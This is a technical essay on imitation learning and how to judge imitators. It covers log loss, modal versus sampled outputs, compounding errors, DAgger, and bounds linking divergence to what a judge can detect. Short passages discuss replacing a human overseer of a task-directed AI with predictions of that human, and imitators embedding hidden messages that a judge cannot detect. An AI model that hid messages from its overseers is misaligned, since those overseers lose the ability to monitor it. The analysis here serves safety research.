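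Log loss also has a practical advantage when the outputs are texts. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) cites a 1979 proof that it is essentially the only proper score that depends solely on the probability assigned to the actual output. With more than two possible outputs, calculating the Brier score requires the probability of every one, which is impractical for texts because nobody can list them all.

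Arbital mentions another advantage of scoring by prediction, which is that it can penalise hidden messages that a judge cannot detect. Under log loss, any probability that an imitator gives to images with such messages reduces the probability left for the images that the human would produce. Giving 99% of its probability to images with hidden messages would raise the imitator's loss by at least 4.6 nats. The protection is weaker against small faults, since giving those images 1% would add as little as 0.01 nats.

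### Long outputs are always improbable

Even a perfect imitator, which knows the exact probabilities of the agent's outputs, has almost no chance of predicting a long text in full. If English carries about one bit of information per letter, the figure Shieber used, a typical text of 1,000 letters has a probability of about $2^{-1000}$, or 1 in $10^{301}$. The agreement rate on whole texts is therefore close to zero for both good and bad imitators.

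Log loss still works because it adds up over the parts of a text. The probability of a text is the probability of its first word, times that of the second word given the first, and so on:

$$-\log Q(y) = -\sum_t \log Q(y_t \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}).$$

Dividing the total loss by the output's length gives a loss per word or letter, which can separate good imitators from bad ones. For some outputs, such as the product of two secret prime numbers, even computing the probability may be hard.

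Predicting one word at a time also makes the agreement rate usable again, but an imitator that always picks the most likely word has the same fault as the modal predictor. If the 70/30 agent answers ten times, the most likely sequence is ten "yes" answers, with a probability of 2.8%. Each sequence of seven "yes" and three "no" answers has a probability of only 0.2%, but there are 120 of them, which together make up 27% of the agent's runs. The most likely sequence leaves out "no" entirely, although 97% of the agent's runs include it at least once.

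### A remark made in one round out of a hundred

Yudkowsky (2015) raised a similar problem in a discussion with Christiano on Arbital about a "genie", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI that carries out a series of limited orders from a human (Arbital, *Task-directed AGI*). Christiano suggested replacing the human with predictions of what the human would say. He claimed that if the human behaved sensibly, this substitute would fail catastrophically only if the genie itself would have failed, or if a prediction seemed obviously and badly wrong.

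In Yudkowsky's counterexample, the human would make an important remark in at least one out of a hundred rounds of orders. The best guess for any given round is that the human will not make it. But if the remark is missing from all hundred rounds, the result is a catastrophe, even though each prediction looked reasonable.

Suppose first that the rounds are independent and the human makes the remark with a probability of 1% in each. A predictor that always gives the most likely answer is right in 99% of rounds but never makes the remark. Over a run of 100 rounds, the human makes it at least once with a probability of $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$, and so does an imitator that samples with the right probability. In the other 37% of runs the human never makes it, so on this assumption the genie was already unsafe with a real human in charge.

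Yudkowsky probably had a more reliable human in mind, and he expected Christiano to reply that such a person becomes very likely to make the remark once it is overdue. Suppose the human always makes it exactly once in 100 rounds, in a randomly chosen round. If the human has not made it before round $k$, the chance of hearing it in that round is $1/(101-k)$, which is 1% in the first round, 2% in the 51st, 50% in the 99th and 100% in the last. A modal predictor that kept track of earlier rounds would make the remark by the end. Leaving it out of the final round would be a gross error, which Christiano's claim already allows for.

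Yudkowsky had two answers to this. First, a system that can predict only part of what the human would say might make this error. For instance, a system that looked at each order separately would not account for the remark being overdue and would put its chance at 1% every time. Second, there may be no final round, only a gradual decline over a million simulated rounds. If the chance stayed at 1%, the human would make the remark about 10,000 times in those rounds, while the modal predictor would never make it.

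Christiano's expected reply is therefore sound only if the human keeps track of what remains unsaid and the imitator can see the same record. Sampling from the right probabilities doesn't rely on a deadline, but the imitator must still see whatever the human's behaviour depends on. Sampling is also sensitive to small errors in the probabilities. An imitator that gave the remark a 0.5% chance per round would make it at least once in only 39% of runs of 100 independent rounds, although its expected log loss would be 0.002 nats per round above the minimum.

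The same discussion includes a case with ten safety checks, in which a human might be likely to miss a problem at each check but almost certain to catch it at least once. If the chance of catching it were 40% each time and the checks were independent, the human would catch it at least once 99.4% of the time ($1 - 0.6^{10}$), while a modal predictor would miss it on all ten. Yudkowsky thought this exact case unlikely, because a real person's misses would be correlated. He worried more about the general possibility that small, systematic differences could add up to a catastrophe.

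He also questioned what "obviously wrong" means. Suppose a human can look into ten barrels and the AI cannot. The first nine contain red balls, so the AI predicts the human will say "red" again, but the tenth contains white balls. The prediction was reasonable given the record, but obviously wrong to anyone who could see the balls. Yudkowsky mostly accepted Christiano's position, provided that a "good enough" prediction meant an actually accurate one. Agreement rates and log loss both measure actual accuracy, but only where someone has recorded what the human did.

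### Why the most likely text reads badly

Language models showed in practice what happens when a system always chooses its most likely output. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and developers must choose a method for turning these probabilities into text. In an experiment now mainly of historical interest, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, 2019) gave OpenAI's GPT-2 the openings of web documents and used several such methods to produce 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens.

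Holtzman and colleagues found that 74% of the continuations produced by greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, ended in a repeating loop. The rate was 29% for beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and looks for the most probable one overall, and 0.28% for human text. They also measured perplexity, the number of equally likely options that would give the same log loss per token. Under GPT-2, human text had a perplexity of 12.4 and greedy text 1.5, so the greedy text was far more predictable to the model.

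Part of the explanation is that the single most probable sequence is usually untypical, even under a perfect model, as with the ten "yes" answers. GPT-2 also had a defect, since each repetition of a phrase raised the probability of another. Holtzman and colleagues suggested a third cause, that people avoid stating the obvious. They doubted that larger models trained to predict one word at a time would solve the problem. The experiment does not separate these causes.

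Text sampled directly from GPT-2's probabilities had a perplexity of 22.7, nearly twice the human figure, and often made no sense. If the probabilities had been right, the samples would have been just like the human text. Holtzman and colleagues blamed the tens of thousands of tokens that each had a tiny probability but were too likely as a group. Their remedy, nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold $p$, rescales them to sum to 1 and samples from those. With $p = 0.95$, perplexity was 13.1 and the looping rate 0.36%, both close to the human values.

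Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, later gave a theoretical explanation. They proved that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every token the system picks has some chance of occurring in real text, but it also excludes some things people do say. Nucleus sampling gives most tokens a probability of zero, so its log loss on human text would be infinite. For this reason, it at first scored almost zero when Holtzman and colleagues trained a classifier to separate human from machine text using the model's probabilities and people's ratings of how typical each text was, although people liked its output. Once the researchers mixed a little of the original distribution back in, it scored best of all the methods.

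This trade-off is usually worthwhile for ordinary prose, but it wouldn't be for Yudkowsky's remark. If an imitator gave the remark a 1% probability and silence 99%, silence alone would exceed the 95% threshold and the remark would never appear.

### Lost diversity in recent models

Newer models rarely get stuck in loops, but they often give the same few answers to open-ended requests. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, had each of 25 models answer 100 such requests 50 times each. They then measured how similar the responses were in meaning, on a scale where unrelated responses score between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average for responses from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

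These figures are hard to interpret because any two answers to the same request have a lot in common. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that between 20% and 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas also scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so the shared request explains only part of the effect. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the responses compared it to a river. Neither study collected human responses. If most people also chose a river, the models would be good imitators of people on this question.

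*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) comes closer to comparing models with people. Parikh asked 105 models for one-word answers to 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", up to eight times each. For "Pick a word", 46% of the answers were "serendipity". In 20 categories, he could compare the models' answers with published records of the first example people gave. On average, the models' most common answer made up 69% of their answers, and people's most common answer made up 36% of theirs. "Oak" made up 95% of the models' trees and 31% of people's, so a judge who answered "imitator" on hearing "oak" would have an advantage of 0.64. The models also rarely gave some answers that were common among people. "Orange" was the first fruit for 14% of people but appeared in only 3 of 828 model answers.

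"Oak" is an acceptable answer. In the 14 categories with full human data, 92% of the models' favourite answers were also given by at least one person. The difference shows only in how often each answer appears. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) makes this point about mode collapse, the tendency of a trained model to concentrate on a few high-scoring outputs. A reviewer who grades outputs one at a time for quality will not notice the difference.

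Parikh's comparison has limits. The people were American undergraduates from around 2004 who were listing as many examples as they could, and the models weren't told to answer as a random person would. The results therefore show only that the models' default answers would make a poor sample of human answers. The models might still be able to imitate people if asked to.

Some of the concentration comes from the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by West and Potts that models with this training do worse than raw predictors on tasks that call for unpredictable outputs. Training a model to maximise a reward could concentrate probability just as maximising agreement does, because the expected reward is highest when the model puts all the probability on the best-rated answer.

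However, Parikh's results from open models point to an earlier stage of training, when the model learns to predict example answers. For the largest model he tested at every stage, the share of answers matching the common choice of the 105 models rose from 23% to 54% during that stage and hardly changed afterwards. Part of the rise may only reflect the model learning to answer questions at all. The raw predictors already ranked the common answer first among the leading candidates in 56% to 68% of categories, so later training strengthened an existing preference.

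Schaeffer and colleagues showed that changing the prompt reliably produces more varied responses. Parikh found the same in a smaller test, but the variety was limited. When he asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, they named 12 different fruits instead of 4, and 44% of the answers were "durian". Matching people can also require less variety. When asked to name a country, 66% of the people named the United States, their own country. The models named it twice in 820 answers and spread the rest over Japan, France, Canada and others.

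## Tolerated error rates: what is counted, and how errors accumulate

Someone who plans to replace the agent with an imitator may care less about matching probabilities than about how often the imitator does something the agent would not have done. A requirement such as "at most 0.1% errors" is less precise than it looks, because one imitator that meets it can waste a thousand times as many steps as another.

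### What the rate counts

Suppose a run has 1,000 outputs, each with a 0.1% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the whole run is correct with probability $0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$, so about 63% of runs contain at least one error. To keep 99% of runs free of errors, the error rate per output would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000. But errors may cluster. If one run in a thousand is wrong from start to finish and the rest are perfect, the error rate per output is still 0.1%, but only 0.1% of runs contain an error. In general, if the error rate per output is $\varepsilon$ and a run has $H$ outputs, the share of runs with an error can be anywhere from $\varepsilon$ to $H\varepsilon$, capped at 100%.

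An average error rate can also hide complete failure on some inputs. If one refund request in a thousand concerns goods bought abroad, an imitator of the clerk could get every such request wrong and still meet the 0.1% limit. A limit that applied to every input would rule this out, but a developer can rarely show from records that an imitator meets it, because the records may include no requests of that kind.

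A guarantee about a learned imitator also depends on whether the training records happen to be representative, so the bound from Foster and colleagues holds only with probability at least $1-\delta$. Theorists call a guarantee "probably approximately correct", or PAC, if it limits the error rate to at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. It doesn't limit how bad the imitator can be if the records are unrepresentative.

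For $|\Pi|$ candidate policies and $n$ recorded runs, the bound is proportional to $\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$, so reducing $\delta$ requires far fewer additional runs than reducing $\varepsilon$. With 1,000 candidates, lowering $\delta$ from 1% to one in a million takes only 1.8 times as many runs, while lowering $\varepsilon$ by the same factor takes 10,000 times as many.

When the agent's behaviour varies, the error rate also needs a baseline, because a perfect copy of the 70/30 agent disagrees with it 42% of the time. The two agree on all of ten successive answers only 0.4% of the time. Subtracting the 42% from an imitator's error rate does not work, because an imitator that always says "yes" would then score better than a perfect copy.

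Total variation distance is a better baseline. It equals the lowest rate of disagreement that the agent and imitator could reach if they coordinated their random choices. Suppose an agent says "yes" 70% of the time and "no" otherwise, while its imitator says each half the time. If both choose using the same roll of a hundred-sided die, the agent can say "yes" on 1 to 70 and the imitator on 1 to 50, so they differ only on 51 to 70, which is 20% of rolls. A perfect copy scores zero, and for an agent that always acts the same way in the same situation, the distance equals the ordinary error rate.

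### How one early error can cost the rest of a run

Which situations errors are counted in matters most when the imitator acts many times in a row. Developers usually measure the error rate on the agent's recorded runs, but in use the imitator's own actions determine what it faces next. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the run's length.

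Suppose an agent always acts the same way in the same situation. Let $e_t$ be the probability that the imitator would choose a different action at step $t$ of one of the agent's own runs, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average of $e_t$ over the $H$ steps. Each step has a penalty between 0 and 1, where 1 means the step is wasted.

Now let the imitator act alone. Until its first error, it meets the same situations as the agent would have met, so the probability that the first error comes at step $t$ is at most $e_t$. After that error it may be somewhere the agent never went, like a car that has left its lane when every recorded drive stayed in it. The training records contain no example of what to do there. In the worst case the imitator wastes step $t$ and every later step, $H - t + 1$ in all. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

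$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} e_t\,(H-t+1) \;\le\; H \sum_{t=1}^{H} e_t \;=\; H^2 \varepsilon.$$

One factor of $H$ arises because a longer run has more chances for an error, and the other because each error can spoil more steps.

The imitator need not be strange for this to happen. Recall the agent that alternates between "yes" and "no". An imitator that works out each answer from the previous one, and slips once in a thousand times, will be out of step with the agent after its first slip and will stay so until it slips again. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, quote a formula from Kääriäinen (2006) for the expected number of mistakes in a sequence-prediction problem. It fits this imitator exactly:

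$$\frac{H}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{H+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}.$$

For $H = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$, that comes to 284 mistakes. *COMS 6998-4 Fall 2017* (2017), a set of lecture notes, describes a similar case in which the learner has no example of how to recover, because the expert never made a mistake.

All the imitators in the following table have an error rate of 0.1% on the agent's own runs of 1,000 steps.

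| How the errors behave | Runs with an error | Wasted steps per run, on average |
|---|---|---|
| One run in a thousand is wrong throughout | 0.1% | 1 |
| Independent errors, each affecting one step | 63% | 1 |
| Each error puts the imitator out of step until the next | 63% | 284 |
| The first error ruins the rest of the run | 63% | 368 |
| Every run begins with an error that ruins it | 100% | 1,000 |

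The last imitator is wrong only at the first of its thousand steps, so its average error rate is 0.1%, but it loses everything. This loss equals $H^2\varepsilon$, so nobody can improve the bound without a further assumption.

The count of 284 mistakes also depends on what the agent would do after a slip. If the agent follows a fixed timetable, all 284 answers are wrong. If it says the opposite of the previous answer, it would have continued from the slip as the imitator did, and only the slip was an error. Someone has to ask the agent what it would do after the slip to know which count is right.

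### DAgger: asking the agent about the imitator's situations

Ross and colleagues based a training method called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) on such questions. The first imitator learns from the agent's recorded runs. Then the imitator acts, and the agent states what it would have done in each situation. The developer adds these answers to the dataset, trains a new imitator on the whole dataset and repeats the process. At the end, the developer keeps the version that does best on a validation test. In early rounds, the agent may also take some of the actions itself, because a poor imitator would reach situations that a better one will never meet.

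The theory behind it replaces the agent with the imitator one step at a time. Let the imitator act for the first $t$ steps of a run and the agent for the rest. Each increase of $t$ by one matters only if the imitator would choose differently from the agent at the step that changes hands. If $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost when the agent takes over immediately afterwards, and $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate in the situations that the imitator brings about, the extra cost over the whole run is at most

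$$u H \varepsilon.$$

With 1,000 steps, an error rate of 0.1% and $u = 3$, the imitator wastes at most three steps per run on average.

The bound improves only if $u$ is small. A driver who finds the car half a metre out of its lane can steer back within a few steps, so $u$ is small there. If the wrong action took the car over a cliff, even the best driver could not recover, $u$ could be as large as $H$, and the bound would again be quadratic in $H$. The $\varepsilon$ in the formula may also be larger than the error rate on the agent's runs, because the imitator has to handle awkward situations as well as normal ones. DAgger guarantees only that some version of the imitator will do nearly as well as the best single candidate could have done on the situations collected.

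Ross and colleagues reported that DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering in the racing game Super Tux Kart, where it imitated a person, and at playing Super Mario Bros., where it imitated a near-optimal planning program.

The method is awkward to use with human agents. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) notes that people find it difficult to give corrections while control keeps switching between them and the machine. In a variant called HG-DAgger, the person watches, takes over when the system enters an unsafe state and hands control back once it is safe. Frequent switching is not a problem when the agent is another program. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applies the method to language models that carry out tasks over many steps, with a teacher model supplying the action for each situation the student model reaches.

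### Learning the distribution of whole runs

For more than a decade, the quadratic bound was the standard argument for using methods like DAgger instead of plain behaviour cloning. Foster and colleagues showed that the difference is smaller than it seemed when behaviour cloning is trained with log loss, which most developers already used.

Log loss adds up over the steps of a run, so an imitator that minimises the total is also the one that gives the recorded runs, taken as wholes, the highest probability. Standard statistical theory then limits how far its distribution over whole runs can be from the agent's. Foster and colleagues measured this with the squared Hellinger distance,

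$$D_H^2(P,Q) = \sum_y \left(\sqrt{P(y)} - \sqrt{Q(y)}\right)^2,$$

where $y$ now stands for a complete run. With probability at least $1-\delta$ it is no more than $2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$, and $H$ does not appear.

The next step is to count errors by the run. Imagine letting the agent act and checking at each step whether the imitator would have done the same, or letting the imitator act and checking against the agent. The probability of at least one disagreement is equal in both cases, because until the first one the two pass through the same situations. Moving from the agent's situations to the imitator's, which cost a factor of $H$ in the older argument, now costs nothing. For an agent that always acts the same way in the same situation, the probability of any disagreement in a run is at most four times the squared Hellinger distance. If the total reward for a run lies between 0 and $R$,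 the imitator's expected reward falls short of the agent's by at most

$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

With 1,000 candidates, 1,000 recorded runs and $\delta = 1\%$, the shortfall is at most 9.8% of $R$, whether a run has ten steps or ten thousand.

This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's result. They assumed a given average error per step, which can occur even when every run contains an error. Foster and colleagues directly bounded the share of runs that contain an error, under three conditions.

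- The case must be realizable, with an exact copy of the agent among the candidates.
- The total reward must be bounded. If a run earns a single point for success at the end, $R$ is 1 and length drops out. If every step can earn a point, $R$ equals $H$ and the loss grows in proportion to length, as it does for DAgger when errors are easy to repair.
- The imitator must use the same parameters at every step, as language models do. With a separate choice among ten rules at each of 1,000 steps, there would be $10^{1000}$ candidates, whose logarithm is 2,303 instead of 6.9, and the dependence on length would return.

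Log loss matters less when every candidate always acts the same way in the same situation and one of them fits the records perfectly, because counting errors then gives a similar guarantee. But if training stops slightly short of the best fit, counting errors per step can multiply the effect of the remaining error by $H$, whereas log loss does not.

Foster and colleagues proved that under these conditions, no method can improve on the result for every set of candidates, even if it can question the agent during training. Questions can still help in particular cases. In a two-step task the researchers constructed, the agent's first action is random and follows a complicated pattern, but its second is simple. A learner with only the records has to copy the first action well. DAgger can get the first action wrong, learn from the agent how to correct the mistake, and earn the full reward without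 copying the agent well.

### Agents that vary and agents that slip

The guarantee is weaker when the agent's behaviour is random, because the shortfall in reward then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$. A single output gives little information about a frequency, which is also why a judge needs so many answers to tell 69% from 70%. With the figures used above, and ignoring constant factors, 1,000 runs give a shortfall of about 1% of $R$ for a predictable agent and 11% for a highly variable one. With 100,000 runs, the shortfalls are about 0.01% and 1%. Where every step can earn a point, imitating a variable agent may require a number of runs proportional to $H^2$, even if the learner can question the agent. The number is proportional to $H$ if no single action changes the eventual total by much.

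A different problem arises when the agent makes mistakes that nobody wants copied. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, studied an expert who acts correctly most of the time but does something else with probability $\eta$ at each step. The learner has to match the reward the expert would have earned without slips. If it learns only from recorded runs, the number it needs can grow in proportion to $(1-\eta)^{-(H+2)}$, where $H$ is the number of steps per run. With slips at 1% of steps and 1,000 steps per run, that is about 24,000 times as many runs as for a short task with a faultless expert. Almost every recorded run contains a slip, so the records mostly show what happens after one.

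Sriraman and colleagues proved that a number of rounds proportional to $H^2$ is enough if the learner can act and ask the same fallible expert what to do at each step, and if the nature of the expert's slips is known. They tested this by training models to add 31 numbers modulo 7 with an expert that slipped 20% of the time. They also trained models to solve school mathematics problems with an expert model set to answer very erratically. On both tasks, learning by asking the expert worked much better than learning from records. The two approaches did about equally well when the expert was reliable.

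A perfect copy of a clerk who mistypes 1% of amounts also mistypes 1% of amounts. An imitator that always types the intended amount is, strictly, a worse imitation, and an indistinguishability test or a log loss would penalise it. Anyone who sets a tolerated error rate therefore has to decide whether to measure errors against what the agent does or what the agent meant to do.

### Experiments on run length

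Foster and colleagues tested their theory with neural networks as agents, and gave each imitator its agent's architecture so that it could copy the agent exactly. They varied the length of the runs from 50 to 500 steps in Walker2d, a simulation in which a stick figure learns to walk, and BeamRider, an Atari shooting game. They made both agents act predictably and rescaled the rewards so that each agent always earned about 1. For a given number of recorded runs, the imitators' shortfall in reward hardly changed with length in Walker2d. In BeamRider it shrank as runs got longer, perhaps because longer runs contain more examples.

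The results of the text experiment were less clear. The agent was a small language model that completed strings of three kinds of brackets, closing each bracket in the right order. A completion earned 1 if it was valid and 0 otherwise. The imitators did worse as the completions became longer. Foster and colleagues' explanation was that keeping track of more brackets requires a more complicated policy. The size of the agent's network weights, which they used as a rough measure of complexity, grew with length. That supports their explanation, but the experiment did not vary length and complexity separately.

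They also compared measures that developers could use to judge an imitator before deployment. In Walker2d, the log loss on unseen records predicted well the reward an imitator would earn when it acted alone. The average squared difference between its actions and the agent's predicted reward less well, since some imitators with almost the same squared error earned quite different rewards.

### Actions on a continuous scale

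Error rates are not a useful measure when actions are quantities such as steering angles, because an imitator will almost never match the agent's action exactly. Steering at 3.0001 degrees when the agent steers at 3 counts as an error. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) showed in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a learner can get arbitrarily close to the agent's action on average and still have an error rate of 100%. The results of Ross and Bagnell and of Foster and colleagues require a low error rate, or something equivalent to one, so they guarantee nothing for predictable agents with continuous actions.

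Developers can count an action as correct if it is close enough, but small differences may then grow. Simchowitz and colleagues constructed control problems in which the agent acts smoothly and predictably, and the effects of any disturbance die away exponentially fast whether or not the agent is in control. Even so, any imitator that is smooth, reacts only to the current state, and has no randomness beyond a fixed amount of noise can end up with an error over $H$ steps at least $1.05^H$ times the error achievable on the agent's own runs, up to constant factors and a ceiling. That factor is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

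Their proof uses two systems that look the same in the demonstrations. Each system has its own agent, who keeps it stable but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but it would not match the demonstrations. Any rule the imitator learns will destabilise at least one of the systems, where each small deviation leads to a larger correction in the wrong direction. In a simulation of such a problem, random actions at first caused larger errors than the learned imitators, but those errors did not build up, and random actions eventually did better than all of the imitators.

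Simchowitz and colleagues also found ways to avoid exponential growth in error, several of which roboticists already use. One is action chunking, in which the imitator chooses several actions at once without checking the results in between. Another is a policy whose randomness varies with the situation. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states also prevent the problem, even for plain behaviour cloning. If the system itself is unstable, though, no method that learns only from recorded runs can avoid exponential growth in the worst case.

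*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) compares how fast errors grow with and without action chunks. For an imitator that reacts to the current state, errors can compound as fast as $2^H$ over $H$ steps. With chunks of $k$ actions, the limit is of the order of $(k+1)^{H/k}$. For 100 steps and chunks of ten, that is about $10^{10}$ instead of $10^{30}$, which is much smaller but still too large to be a useful guarantee. A policy that chooses every action separately but bases it on an older state does equally well in this analysis. The benefit therefore seems to come from reacting less directly to recent errors rather than from making fewer decisions.

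These are worst cases. Walker2d also has continuous actions, and errors did not build up with length there.

### Must language models drift off course?

Language models choose from a finite list of tokens, so the results on continuous actions do not apply to them directly. But a well-known argument predicts exponential failure for them too. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes it from slides by the AI researcher Yann LeCun. If each token has a probability $e$ of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, and errors are independent, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

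$$(1-e)^n.$$

If each token has an independent error probability of $e = 0.1\%$, the probability of an error-free output is 37% for 1,000 tokens and 0.005% for 10,000. LeCun concluded from this kind of calculation that autoregressive language models cannot be made factual or controllable.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions the assumptions that errors are independent and that the model can never recover from one. According to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman. Fridman asked whether the process might instead correct itself.

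The result is very different if the model can recover from errors. Suppose a model goes off course with a probability of 0.1% at each token, and once off course returns with a probability of 10% at each token. Over a long text, the share of tokens that are off course settles at $0.001/(0.001+0.1) \approx 1\%$. Recovery does not change the chance that 1,000 tokens contain no error, which is 37%. A slip in a mathematical argument does not matter if the model notices and corrects it and the end is right, but in a command that deletes files, the first error may be the only one that matters.

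Dropping the assumption that errors are independent does not always favour the model, because one error can lead to others, as in GPT-2's repeating loops. Miranda proposes measuring whether a formula that allows for recovery fits the results of real systems better than $(1-e)^n$. If it does, LeCun's argument is wrong about those systems, even though its algebra is correct.

The formula also treats $e$ as the same for texts of any length. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, apply the theory of whole runs to text. If one of the candidate models matches the source of the training texts exactly, and text quality is scored from 0 to 1, the imitator's average score is below the source's by at most the Hellinger distance between the imitator and the source. For 1,000 candidates, a million training texts and $\delta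 = 1\%$, this bound is about 0.005 at any length. Real language models have far more possible settings, so the number is only an illustration, but it shows that generating one token at a time does not by itself make long texts fail.

The guarantee no longer holds if none of the candidates can copy the source, and Rohatgi and colleagues proved that errors can then grow with length. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found the same pattern in experiments on tasks where the learner sees only part of the situation. Behaviour cloning's shortfall grew strongly with the length of the run, and DAgger's grew less. Foster and colleagues had seen little growth in similar tasks when an exact copy was possible. The difference suggests that the growth comes mainly from what the imitator cannot represent, and less from a shortage of examples.

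## How far low log loss limits what a judge can detect

Every judge will do badly if the avoidable part of the log loss, the KL divergence, is close to zero over everything the judge sees. This guarantee would be useful because log loss is much easier to estimate than the best judge's advantage, but long outputs rarely come close to meeting the condition. Recent theoretical work is therefore aimed at guarantees against weaker judges.

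### Pinsker's inequality

For any two distributions, with the divergence in nats, Pinsker's inequality states that

$$d_{TV}(P,Q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)}.$$

The coin-tossing imitator of the 70/30 agent has a KL divergence of 0.082 nats, so no judge's advantage on one answer can exceed $\sqrt{0.041} = 0.203$. The best judge's actual advantage is 0.2, so the bound is almost exact here.

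When a judge sees several independent answers, their divergences add up. The imitator that says "yes" 69% of the time diverges from the agent by 0.000235 nats per answer. Pinsker's inequality therefore limits a judge's advantage to 0.11 over 100 answers and 0.34 over 1,000, while the true values are 0.09 and 0.27. Over 10,000 answers the limit comes to 1.08, which rules out nothing, since no advantage can exceed 1. Once the divergence passes 2 nats, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality is more useful:

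$$d_{TV}(P,Q) \le \sqrt{1 - e^{-D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)}}.$$

It gives 0.95 for 10,000 answers, and the true value is 0.72.

For long texts, these bounds guarantee little unless the divergence per token is very small. To guarantee that no judge has an advantage above 0.01 on a text of 1,000 tokens, Pinsker's inequality requires a total divergence of at most 0.0002 nats, or 0.0000002 nats per token. A developer imitating a human writer cannot check that the imitator meets this limit, because that would require knowing the writer's entropy just as precisely. When the agent is itself a language model, its probabilities are available, as Chen, Huang and colleagues point out in *The Coverage Principle* (2025), and the developer can estimate the divergence directly.

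### A large loss that a judge barely notices

The inequality does not work in reverse, because log loss can be high even when the total variation distance is small. Suppose a clerk refers one request in a hundred to his manager, and an imitator copies the clerk well except that it never refers anything. The total variation distance is 0.01, so a judge who sees one decision can do little better than guess. But the log loss is infinite, because the imitator gives zero probability to referrals, which the clerk sometimes makes.

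The same gap appears with finite losses. If the imitator refers one request in a million instead of none, its KL divergence is 0.082 nats, equal to the coin-tosser's to three decimal places. Yet the best judge has an advantage of 0.01 against this imitator and 0.2 against the coin-tosser. All of the imitator's divergence comes from referrals, which should occur 1% of the time but occur 10,000 times too rarely.

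Ordinary training can produce infinite losses. Chen and colleagues analyse an agent with one rare output and an imitator that minimises log loss on the training records by giving each output its frequency in them. If the clerk refers 1% of requests, there is a 37% chance that 100 records contain no referrals, in which case the imitator gives referrals a probability of zero. Its expected KL divergence is infinite however many records there are, because there is always some chance that they don't include the rare output.

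### A low loss with outputs that anyone can spot

Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, describe an imitator with the opposite fault. With probability 1% it uses a competent model $G$, and with probability 99% it produces noise. They credit the argument to van den Oord and Dambre. Whatever the agent produces, the imitator gives it at least a hundredth of the probability that $G$ does:

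$$-\ln Q(y) \le -\ln\bigl(0.01\, G(y)\bigr) = -\ln G(y) + \ln 100.$$

The noise therefore adds at most $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ nats to the loss on any output, however long. Suppose $G$ has a loss of 2,000 nats on a page of about 2,900 letters, or one bit per letter. The noisy imitator's loss on that page is at most 0.23% higher, yet when asked to write a page it produces gibberish 99% of the time.

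The effect is just as strong for images. Theis and colleagues noted that even for 32-by-32-pixel images, the losses of different models can differ by thousands of nats, so a difference of 4.6 nats would hardly show in a comparison.

None of this conflicts with Pinsker's inequality. If $G$ copies the agent exactly, the noisy imitator's divergence over the whole page is about 4.6 nats, far too large for the inequality to limit what a judge can detect. It looks small only when divided by the length of the text, which gives 0.0016 nats per letter. Developers usually report loss per token, and a reader can't tell from that figure whether the text has a slight fault in every sentence or a gross fault at the start.

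A system can also produce good outputs despite a bad log loss. One that stores its training images and replays them with imperceptible changes will produce convincing pictures but assign almost no probability to new ones. Theis and colleagues concluded that log loss and the appearance of samples are largely independent when outputs are high-dimensional.

The examples from Theis and colleagues prove that log loss can be a poor guide to whether a model fools a judge, but not that it usually is. Nobody would build the noisy imitator on purpose, and training that minimises log loss favours removing the noise, because doing so recovers up to 4.6 nats per text. Theis and colleagues also cite a 2013 experiment in which models with better log loss were better at fooling human observers. They caution that the experiment used small image patches and that all its models had been trained on log loss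 or something close to it, so the correlation might disappear for models trained in other ways.

### Coverage: can the imitator produce a good output at all?

The noisy imitator can still be useful to someone who can recognise a good page. If they asked for 460 pages, they would have a 99% chance of getting at least one from $G$. Developers do something similar with best-of-$N$ sampling, in which a model produces $N$ responses to a request and a scoring program picks the best.

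Chen and colleagues proposed a measure for this use. Their coverage profile is the share of the agent's outputs that the imitator makes at least $N$ times too rare:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \Pr_{y \sim P}\left[\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)} \ge N\right].$$

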